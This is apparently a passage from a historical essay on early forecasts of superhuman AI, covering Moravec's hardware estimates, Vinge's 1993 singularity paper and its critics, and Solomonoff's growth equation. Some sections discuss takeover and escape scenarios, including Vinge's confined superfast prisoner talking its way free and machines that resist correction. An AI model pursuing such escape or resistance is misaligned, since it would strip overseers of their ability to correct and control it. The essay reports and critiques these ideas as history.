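The last row roughly matches what the sharpest critics believed. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority thought that single neurons might be so capable that existing computers were ten orders of magnitude short. The largest computers of the time managed about $10^{11}$ operations a second, so the minority's view put the brain at about $10^{21}$. If the trend held, even that meant a delay of only about half a century.

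This made the method persuasive, because biologists could dispute every number in the retina calculation without moving the forecast date beyond the lifetimes of people already born. Kurzweil later relied on the same tolerance for error with his own estimates of the brain's computing power.

But the forecast is much more sensitive to the price trend than to the estimate of the brain's computing power. It requires the price to halve 21 times between 1988 and 2030. If each halving takes three years instead of two, the $1,000 machine arrives in 2051, as long a delay as a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would cause. The formula gives a date only for the hardware. Moravec had to assume separately that somebody would know how to program it, and changing $E$ does not account for the possibility that nobody would.

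### McCarthy and the missing ideas

Many of the leading AI researchers thought the field lacked ideas more than computing power. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, his adviser, who had named the field, joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Seventeen days after the date on Moravec's essay, McCarthy filed his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times more powerful. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if they were programmed well enough.

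McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to do everything the visual system does to one image. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew how to solve vision by brute force and lacked only speed, he could have demonstrated it on a single picture. McCarthy also called the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false", but Moravec kept the claim in the *Analog* version.

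That version still has a good answer to the point about time. Moravec was programming a vehicle to avoid obstacles using a television camera, and each picture took several minutes to process. Testing a change to the program meant processing dozens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so he could not try them. Fast computers would therefore help researchers find the missing ideas. McCarthy partly agreed, conceding that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

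At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Marvin Minsky at first seemed to expect both the ideas and the hardware soon. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, and that it would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. He had certainly expected machines to surpass people, since *The Mind of the Machine*, Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 essay in *Playboy*, quotes him as calling it unreasonable to think they would come close to human intelligence "and then stop". By 1974 he was writing about what existing theories lacked. He thought they broke knowledge into pieces too small to explain common sense, and he proposed larger structures, which he called frames.

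Edward Fredkin, who ran MIT's computing laboratory in the early 1970s, was more concerned with what would follow. He told the historian Pamela McCorduck, for her book *Machines Who Think* (1979), that machines with goals of their own would come eventually, and that people would find it very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than themselves as a slave. Both he and Minsky expected superhuman machines without relying on an estimate of the brain's computing power, so Moravec's calculation mattered mainly because it gave a date.

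Moravec continued to defend the importance of hardware for decades. In *ripples and puddles*, an essay from 2000, he conceded that the view that AI was missing ideas was plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, he accused McCarthy and others of a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that the unconscious part needs trillions of operations a second and a vast store of knowledge.

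Moravec also argued that decades of cheaper computing had helped AI so little because researchers had taken the gains as lower prices rather than faster machines. For about thirty years they used computers that ran about a million instructions a second, first million-dollar mainframes and then workstations. Once their machines became a hundred times faster in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances. This supports his argument about sensing, but it is less clear what it implies for common sense, the problem that worried McCarthy and Minsky.

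### Descendants of our culture

In the *Analog* article, Moravec also considered what would happen after machines matched people. He expected machines to outcompete people even if they were no cleverer. They would cost less to make and maintain, they could live in space without air or gravity, and they could work as engineers on their own successors. He later wrote equations for this feedback. Communities with more machines per person would grow faster, until people were a negligible part of the whole and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

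Moravec thought people should welcome this. He argued that since everyone dies and hopes to live on through children and culture, people should make their culture as capable as possible. He also argued that a civilization that held back its machines would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not handle. But this second argument only shows that capable machines would be useful in an emergency. Someone who wants people to survive the asteroid gains nothing if machines survive in their place. Moravec also assured readers that a machine society would preserve everything we value "for its own benefit", but he gave no argument for this.

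For those who wanted to come along, Moravec proposed moving the mind into a computer. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that imitates them, and lets the conscious patient switch back and forth with a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. At one clump a second, replacing 40 billion neurons would take nearly 13 years. The patient could then think a thousand times faster, make backup copies and share memories with other people. Individuals would gradually merge into a community mind. *Mind Children* made this picture famous. In a passage Rasmus quotes in a review, Moravec wrote that we face "not oblivion" but a future best described as postbiological or even supernatural.

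### The forecast and the machines of 2026

Moravec's later hardware dates were good, and if anything too cautious.

| Forecast | First machines to meet it, or nearly | Year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ for $10 million, before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes, about $6 million | 2004 |
| $10^{13}$ for $1,000, by 2030 | Microsoft's Xbox Series X games console, $499 | 2020 |
| $10^{14}$ in a cheap machine, in the 2020s | Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,999 | 2025 |

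The match is looser than it looks in the table. Graphics chips reach these speeds only when they do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and they have little memory for their speed. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. By that rule, a machine with the computing power of a brain should have ten terabytes, but the Xbox has 16 gigabytes, about 600 times less.

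Matching hardware was clearly not enough to make an Xbox think like a person. McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were inadequate, since most programs of that period would run faster on a modern computer but give the same answers. His other claim, that a well-programmed PDP-10 could be as intelligent as a person, now looks very unlikely, though nobody can rule it out.

The breakthrough in computer vision largely supported Moravec's view that progress depended on computing power. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of its techniques dated from the 1980s, but it also needed more than a million labelled photographs and two gaming graphics cards that together performed about three trillion operations a second. Ideas have also mattered a great deal since then. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had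 halved the computing needed for a given level of language ability roughly every eight months. Many of those algorithms came out of large experiments, as Moravec would have predicted, so the contributions of hardware and ideas are hard to separate.

His estimate also left out the computation needed for learning. A brain that performs $10^{13}$ operations a second performs about $10^{22}$ in thirty years. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, two thousand times as many, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Moravec did expect, in *Power and Presence*, that supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's computing power would process large training sets at the factory, and that the makers would copy the results into ordinary machines.

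Moravec was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he expected robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. Later generations would follow at ten-year intervals, with the adaptability of a mouse, then the imagination of a monkey and finally human reasoning. The vacuum cleaners arrived on time, but the universal robots did not. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while robots that can do general housework are still being trialled. Moravec's paradox would suggest this order, but he had expected machines to acquire reasoning last, building on the skills of animals.

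*Mind Children* put human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, and readers still disagree about whether Moravec meant equivalent hardware or equivalent intelligence. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038. Neither date has passed, so both predictions could still come true. But computers reached his estimate of the brain's power in the early 2000s, so even if machines match human intelligence in 2028, they will do so about 25 years after the hardware that he expected to determine when it arrived.

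## Vernor Vinge's singularity, 1983–1993

Moravec had calculated a rough date for the hardware. Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, accepted that date but argued that nobody could know what the world would be like once machines were more intelligent than people. He had first encountered the problem as a science-fiction writer.

### The story nobody could write

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge's early story about a chimpanzee with a computer link in its brain. Vinge then proposed a sequel about the first human with the same advantage. He later recalled that the editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

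Campbell was right only about stories told from inside a mind that is better than the author's, not just faster. Novelists regularly invent characters cleverer than themselves by taking more time, for example a week to work out what a detective notices in a second. This produces a mind faster than the author's, but not one with thoughts the author could never have. A writer can also show a superhuman mind from outside, through its effects on other people.

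Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence conference. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he said it had occurred to him there that things would be very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. People would no longer be the source of new ideas, so the results would be "in some sense unknowable". In an email selected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge recalled a listener at the panel who thought one version of the singularity, in which society and its tools gradually merge into a larger intelligence, had happened centuries ago.

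Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives that year, and Socrates (2012) reproduces the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* misdates the column to January 1993, two months before Vinge's best-known paper.

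The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which history would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought this prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. He argued that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

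Vinge tried several ways around the difficulty in his novels. In *The Peace War* (1984), war and plague have held technology back. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred people travel forward in time inside bubbles where time stands still, and come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. They argue over whether the cause was war, alien invasion or a passage to some higher form of life, and Vinge never settles the question. Travellers who left only a few years after the others have far better machines, so readers can see technology accelerating towards an event that the book leaves out. In an afterword, Vinge warned that without a great war, his readers might live through a real singularity. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he changed the laws of physics so that superhuman minds can exist only in the outer parts of the galaxy.

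### The 1993 paper

Vinge presented his full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. The central passage of his *Omni* column had been about the limits of human understanding. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) added a list of routes to superhuman intelligence, a range of dates for its arrival, a reason to expect rapid change, and arguments that people could neither prevent the event nor contain what it produced.

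He listed four routes:

- Somebody builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up".
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but how much confidence it justifies depends on how far the routes can fail separately. If each of the four has a 30% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If a single obstacle would block all of them, the chance is still 30%. By Vinge's own account, three of the four depend largely on better hardware, so on these assumptions the chance would be somewhere in between.

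The hardware trend was also the main basis for his dates. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought superhuman machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. This was more cautious than Moravec's early work, which had treated getting enough computing power as nearly the whole problem.

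Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing people with other animals. A species adapts mostly by natural selection, which tests each variation by letting animals live or die. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests even faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and it could use its speed to create even more intelligent successors. He thought the change might take "the blink of an eye". He asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the first machine woke up, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer.

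The comparison is good evidence that a new way of solving problems can matter enormously, but it gives little support to the idea that the change would take only days or months. People have had brains like ours for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time their numbers barely grew. Larger populations, farming and writing later let them advance much faster with the same brains. The comparison also leaves out that people would design the first superhuman machine, whereas no animal designed the first human being. Vinge accepted this point later in the paper, where he wrote that people start the avalanche and have some freedom to choose how it begins.

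### Competition

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and deeply fears it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. A country gains from being first only if the machine works for it, and Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would not be a tool of people, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Governments that believed him would not want to win the race. They would have to find a way to trust one another, which is difficult, but their interests would not conflict.

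The argument is stronger if one takes "every advance" literally. Each step before the last benefits whoever takes it, and nobody knows which step is the last safe one. Vinge expected the researchers themselves to be surprised, because they would think they were just adjusting a few parameters. Governments could then reach an outcome none of them wanted by taking steps that each government had good reason to take.

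So a ban would have to stop useful work well before the danger point, and countries would need a way to check on one another. How hard that checking is depends on the technology. If a desktop computer is enough to build a superhuman machine, inspection is hopeless, but if it takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, inspectors have something to look for. Vinge did not discuss this difference, so his argument shows that a ban would be hard to keep, not that it would be impossible.

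By 1998 Vinge was treating competition as a danger in its own right. In replies to his critics, he imagined two states, each with a military programme to build a superhuman intellect and each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours both take very large risks. He thought this might lead to extinction.

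### Confinement and rules

Drexler had proposed to confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a period of years, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

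At that ratio, a week for the jailers is about 19,000 years for the prisoner. But four years for the prisoner is only two minutes for the jailers, who would hardly have time to read a letter. The prisoner can prepare each message very carefully, but he learns about the jailers only as fast as they reply, and he escapes only as fast as they act. They can also run him more slowly, or switch him off between messages. The more serious difficulty, which also applies to Good's docile machine, is that people have no sure way to check the machine's advice.

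Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, in which a mind is only faster than a human's, from strong superhumanity, in which it is also qualitatively different. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Most speculation, including his own example of the prisoner, assumed the weak kind. He thought the strong kind was a better guide to the future, although he found it hard to describe.

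Another approach is to build rules into the machine, like the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable, so competition would favour unrestricted versions. His argument holds for machines whose failures mainly harm other people, because the owner saves money by leaving the rules out. But a rule that stops a machine from wrecking its owner's business makes the machine more valuable to buyers.

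If neither method worked, Vinge thought the results could be "pretty bad". Humanity might go extinct, and he thought there might be worse possibilities. A superhuman society could still use minds of roughly human ability, and might build some so devoted to one task that people of his own day would have put them in a mental hospital. The only protection he mentioned was Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Vinge liked the idea but conceded that it was hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it.

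### Making people cleverer instead

Vinge spent the last third of his paper on what he called intelligence amplification, meaning the routes to superhuman intelligence through networks and closer links between people and computers. He thought this would very likely be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test.

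Vinge's proposals included better tools for working in groups, computer access that didn't tie people to a desk, and chess tournaments for teams of people and machines. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity first. He noted that a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help people paralysed by a stroke.

Several of these happened. Smartphones let people use computers away from a desk, and in 2023 a woman left unable to speak by a stroke used a brain implant to communicate at about 78 words a minute. That is roughly ten bits a second by the usual estimates of the information in English text, still much slower than Vinge hoped.

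Chess is the best test of whether amplification can keep pace with AI. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played a match in 1998 in which both players used computers. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Vinge was therefore right, for a time, to expect that a team could play better than either a person or a machine alone. But a person helps such a team only while they still do something better than the machine, and the programs kept improving. Within a decade or so, a human partner added little, if anything.

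Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but he admitted he was sure only that it gave people more options. He wrote that amplified individuals would be "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have made people see competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

Even the best outcome worried Vinge. He thought a mind that lived forever without growing would eventually repeat itself like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing may feel little kinship with the person it once was. If minds could also copy and merge parts of themselves, he thought, ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging individuals would no longer apply.

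### Thirteen replies

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique Vinge's idea, among them Good, Moravec, Minsky and Drexler, and he lists them in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. None of those four replied, but thirteen others did. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list. Eight of the comments later appeared in a book as Brin, Broderick and colleagues' *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013).

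Most of these commentators accepted that someone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, which Vinge was used to hearing people doubt. They objected to how fast he expected things to change afterward, and to his claim that nobody could understand what followed.

Hanson made the best objection about speed in his own comment. Students become cleverer as they learn how to learn, but their progress slows because teachers teach the most valuable ideas first. Designers likewise make the easiest improvements first, so their task gets harder as they get better. Computers had been making engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up. He argued that a faster mind makes some work cheaper once, which raises output once but does not keep the growth rate higher afterwards.

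In the email discussion, Hanson added that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, while computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hanson also pointed out that even if faster processors do speed up progress, Vinge's timing depends on how much. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the total to matter, and that their effect could be large once they outweighed human brains. This is a fair answer to the historical evidence, but it leaves open how large the effect would be. (Hanson and Yudkowsky, another of the commentators, took up the dispute again ten years later.)

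The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much better. Many humans were already studying the mind, he argued, and they had not yet made themselves superhuman. A machine would also have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slow organisations.

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko observed that people had been excited first by population growth, then by energy use and space travel, and then by computing, each time at about the point when growth was due to slow. He argued that forecasters naturally pick whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. This fits the earlier history well, but computing has so far been an exception and has kept growing in the nearly thirty years since he wrote.

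Vinge had suggested that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that people, unlike goldfish, can understand things in the abstract, and that this ability matters more than any ranking by intelligence. Anyone who can follow a general explanation, he argued, can learn at least the outline of how a much better mind works.

### Vinge's answer

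Vinge conceded a good deal and reduced his position to two claims: that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence within a few years if technical progress continued, and that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He used "singularity" to mean a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, not to suggest that anything would become infinite.

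This was a retreat from his position in a mid-1990s interview, which appears in Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable". Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no decisive argument for that view, though his intuition still favoured it. He found an alternative increasingly plausible, in which a superhuman mind has a conscious part no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. He also agreed that people should try to work out what superhuman minds would be like, and thought this would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly.

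Others on the list suggested "horizon" as a better word, since a horizon moves back as the observer advances, and people who became cleverer would never reach it. Vinge replied that this assumes the observer stays the same person. It would be odd to say that a four-cell embryo had merely seen further by becoming a child, even though its growth is continuous.

Hanson was disappointed. In the posts selected by Finney and colleagues, he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing and speed. That seems a little harsh, because Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid change and dates that could prove him wrong. But the two claims Vinge would defend are much weaker than those in the paper that made him famous, and they would be true even if the change took a century.

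### Prediction and control

The 1993 paper describes the singularity both as a point where existing models fail and as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Neither description implies the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it, and a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees throughout next month even though nobody can predict the weather that far ahead.

The thermostat can do this because it corrects errors as they appear. It needs a heater that reliably warms the room, and it has to act faster than the room cools. Control therefore requires a rough prediction of what each available action will do, but not a forecast of events. If people could predict nothing about a world with superhuman minds, they would have no control either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his comment, noting that there would then be no reason to try to bring about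 a good singularity instead of a bad one. Vinge's advice to choose the starting conditions carefully makes sense only if the future is partly predictable.

Superhuman intelligence makes some things unpredictable. Anyone who could foresee every move of a better chess player could play just as well. But a spectator who can't guess a single move can still predict who will win. Finney argued that even insects do something similar, without any idea of what people are thinking. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid any large animal, and cockroaches thrive in kitchens. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that known physical and mathematical limits, such as the speed of light, apply to every mind.

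Loss of control requires more than a difference in intelligence. The machine must also have goals that people don't share, some way to act on the world, and the ability to resist correction or act before people can correct it. A superhuman chess program meets none of these conditions, and its owner can unplug it. Vinge addressed these conditions elsewhere in the paper, when he discussed the machine's speed, compared it to a prisoner who wants to get out, and described the competition that leads people to build unrestricted machines. Speed probably matters most. A society that takes years to notice and correct its mistakes might cope with very strange developments over a century but be helpless against milder ones over a week. Vinge therefore hoped for a slow transition, though he did not expect one.

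### If no singularity comes

Vinge never regarded the singularity as certain. When he ranked the possible outcomes in September 1998, he put a very rapid takeoff first. Second was the case in which no singularity occurs because people never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification, which he had considered the easier route in 1993, tied for third.

He gave the software problem a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware:

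$$S = c\log_2 H$$

Here $H$ is the power of the hardware, $S$ the effectiveness of the software, and $c$ a constant. Each doubling of hardware power adds $c$ to the software's effectiveness. If hardware power doubles every two years, it grows about a million times in forty years, while the software's effectiveness rises by only $20c$, at a constant rate. Vinge offered the law as what analysts in 2050 might say if the singularity had failed to arrive, without claiming that it was true.

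Vinge developed the idea in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But if nobody solved the software problem, he argued, large projects would keep failing, buyers would lose interest in hardware they couldn't use, and progress in hardware would stop too. He sketched three futures without a singularity: the great powers return to nuclear confrontation and eventually fight, humanity settles into a long and prosperous golden age, or civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Since a single planet is vulnerable in all three, he thought self-sufficient settlements in space were the best hope for long-term survival.

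The talk corrects a weakness of the singularity idea as a guide to action. If nobody can predict events after 2030, planning for 2100 is pointless, but people will badly need those plans if the singularity does not happen.

### The window in late 2026

Vinge's paper contains two deadlines, and one of them has passed. He wrote that he believed the creation of superhuman intelligence would occur within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. The 2030 limit still has a little over four years to run. (In the *Wired* interview he allowed fifty years, which would extend it to about 2045.)

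He also named signs to watch for, which are more informative at this stage than the dates.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s | No singularity | Processor clock speeds levelled off around 2004 because of heat, but chips kept gaining components and worked more in parallel |
| Engineers still write the most powerful systems step by step | No singularity | No longer true, since the leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data |
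| Biological terms best describe the most powerful systems, within 10 or 15 years of 1998 | Singularity | Neural networks began to dominate image recognition in 2012 |
| Lasting unemployment caused by technology | Singularity | No clear sign in overall employment |

The forecast about biological methods is the most impressive. Vinge predicted that people would accept less predictable systems, even for critical work, because nobody could build very large ones any other way. Something close to this happened with neural networks, which is evidence against the particular failure he feared most, though a version of his mock law may still hold. On many tests, each equal gain by large language models has required multiplying the computing power, and progress has continued largely because companies kept paying for these increases.

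Whether the singularity arrives by 2030 will depend partly on how it is defined. Vinge's criterion was that greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. High test scores can't be enough, because he thought a person with a workstation could already achieve those in 1993. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, but people still choose the goals and check much of the result. Vinge died in March 2024, a year after his first deadline.

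## Self-improvement in an equation and in a program: Solomonoff and Eurisko

Vinge offered only analogies for how fast change would come once a superhuman machine existed, but Ray Solomonoff had published an equation for it in 1985. Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where AI got its name, calculated how quickly a community of computer scientists could grow if more and more of its members were machines. A few years earlier, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had built a program that could rewrite its own rules for making discoveries.

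### Solomonoff's milestones

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) divided progress in AI into seven milestones, of which the field had passed only the first.

| Milestone | What has to exist | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI as a field of research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including the creative kind | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
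| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 or 10 years after B, perhaps |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | The same |
| E | A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in several fields | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About ten years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the start of the model below |

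Solomonoff thought the general theory was the bottleneck. He complained that too few people were working on it, because bright graduate students were leaving for industry to work on expert systems (programs that apply a large stock of facts about one field). He also thought a machine would have to learn English much as a child does, because a word's meaning depends on context in too many ways to program by hand. He was right about that, though the language models of the 2020s learned English without the general theory he expected to come first.

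Milestone E mattered to Solomonoff mainly because machines are easy to copy. Training the first one might cost a great deal, but transferring its memory to the next costs very little. Once one machine can do computer science, the number of computer scientists depends on the price of hardware, which computer scientists themselves bring down.

### The equation

The model has two changing quantities. The size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, is $c$, and it equals 1 at the start, when all the members are people. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is $x$, which also starts at 1. Time $t$ is in years. Then

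$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

In the first equation, $R$ is yearly spending on machines. If $R = 1$, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the entire human community has. In the second equation, the percentage growth of $x$ is proportional to the number of researchers. $A$ is a constant here, unlike the $A$ in the growth equation of the first section. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would double $x$ every four years, so $A = (\ln 2)/4 = 0.1733$.

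To combine the equations, rewrite the second as $dx/dt = Acx$ and divide it by the first. The $x$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{dx}{dc} = \frac{A}{R}c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 1 + \frac{A}{2R}(c^2 - 1)$$

Putting this into the first equation gives Solomonoff's result:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

When $c$ is large, the right-hand side is close to $Ac^2/2$, which is the same hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to world population. The community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive $R$. One finds the date by adding up the time that each small increase in $c$ takes:

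$$T = \int_1^\infty \frac{dc}{A(c^2-1)/2 + R}$$

| Spending $R$ | Years to infinity, Solomonoff | Years to infinity, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His figures are a little over a month too high, but this doesn't affect the argument. More interestingly, the table shows that money matters little, since cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

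### The starting point in 2025

To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he took as enough to match the computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, ten halvings would cut it about a thousandfold by 2025, to $100 million. He started the equation in that year. If people then spent $10 million a year, $R$ would be 0.1 and the infinity would arrive about 11 years later, in 2036.

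Solomonoff's estimate implies that hardware equivalent to one brain would cost $10,000 in 2025. This was fairly accurate, since by Moravec's later figure for the brain, a $1,999 graphics card was about enough that year. But Solomonoff had underestimated both the price of such hardware in 1985 and how fast it would fall, and the two large errors cancelled out. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1985, cost more than $10 million and performed about two billion operations a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Moravec's figure. The price of computing then halved roughly every year and a half, instead of every four years as Solomonoff had assumed.

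The year 2025 also depends on the budget. Somebody spending $1 billion a year instead of $10 million could have started about 27 years earlier, if a Milestone E machine had existed to copy. The date therefore depends much more on the software than on the price of hardware, and Solomonoff's estimate for the software spanned half a century.

### Where the equation stops working

Solomonoff warned that an infinity in a scientific formula usually means that the formula breaks down as one approaches it. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling. The fall so far had depended on radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integration. He could see enough new ones coming to cut the price by several more factors of ten. Beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He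 therefore claimed only that the community would very probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

The equation shows how much he was asking for. This is its path with $R = 0.1$:

| Years from the start | Size of the community | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 10 | 12 | 4 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11 | infinite | none |

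A year before the infinity, the community is only 12 times its original size. It reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before the infinity, when engineers would have to invent, build and sell a new generation of hardware roughly every two weeks, which is too little time to equip a factory.

The community can still grow a hundredfold without anything so extreme. If the price can never halve faster than once a year, however many researchers are at work, the model follows the same path for eight years and then switches to ordinary exponential growth. The community reaches a hundred times its original size after about 14 years, or about 18 if the price can never halve faster than once every two years. Growth never becomes infinite in either case, but Milestone G arrives within a decade of the date Solomonoff gave.

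If research became harder over time, it would weaken Solomonoff's forecast more than slow factories would. The second equation assumes that each halving of the price takes the same amount of work, but Ord notes that keeping Moore's law going has taken ever more labour and money. If each halving took twice as much research as the one before, the infinity would disappear, the community would double only about every five years, and it would take some 36 years to grow a hundredfold. If each halving took more research than the one before, but less than twice as much, the infinity would remain but come later. The forecast depends on how quickly research gets harder, and Solomonoff had no data on this.

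After correcting the proofs, Solomonoff reconsidered two of his estimates. A machine with the capacity of a brain might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had guessed. But he now thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match a scientific community by at least as large a factor, because people communicate so slowly, as Good had argued in 1962.

### A century of inventions in one year

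Solomonoff expected a community a hundred times as large to produce a century's worth of new science every year. He listed relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, the hydrogen bomb, lasers and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving within a single year. He called this "future shock", after Toffler, and pointed out that people had had decades to work out what to do with nuclear energy and had done badly.

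Solomonoff thought the machines could help in two ways. They could explain each new technology in terms that people understand, and he thought people would be foolish to use one they could not understand at all. They could also predict the social effects of a decision. But he noticed that publishing a prediction can change what happens, so there may be several predictions that would each come true if announced. One might be that many people will be hurt, and another that nobody will. He suggested giving the machine ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or letting a person choose. But whoever chooses the prediction also chooses the outcome, so the machine would be helping to govern.

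### From doubling times to generation times

Ord credits Solomonoff with a simpler version of the argument, although it doesn't appear in this form in the 1985 paper. Suppose that machines do all the research needed to make computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on:

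$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4$$

After four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Unlike Solomonoff's model, this version needs no money for extra machines, because the existing ones get faster.

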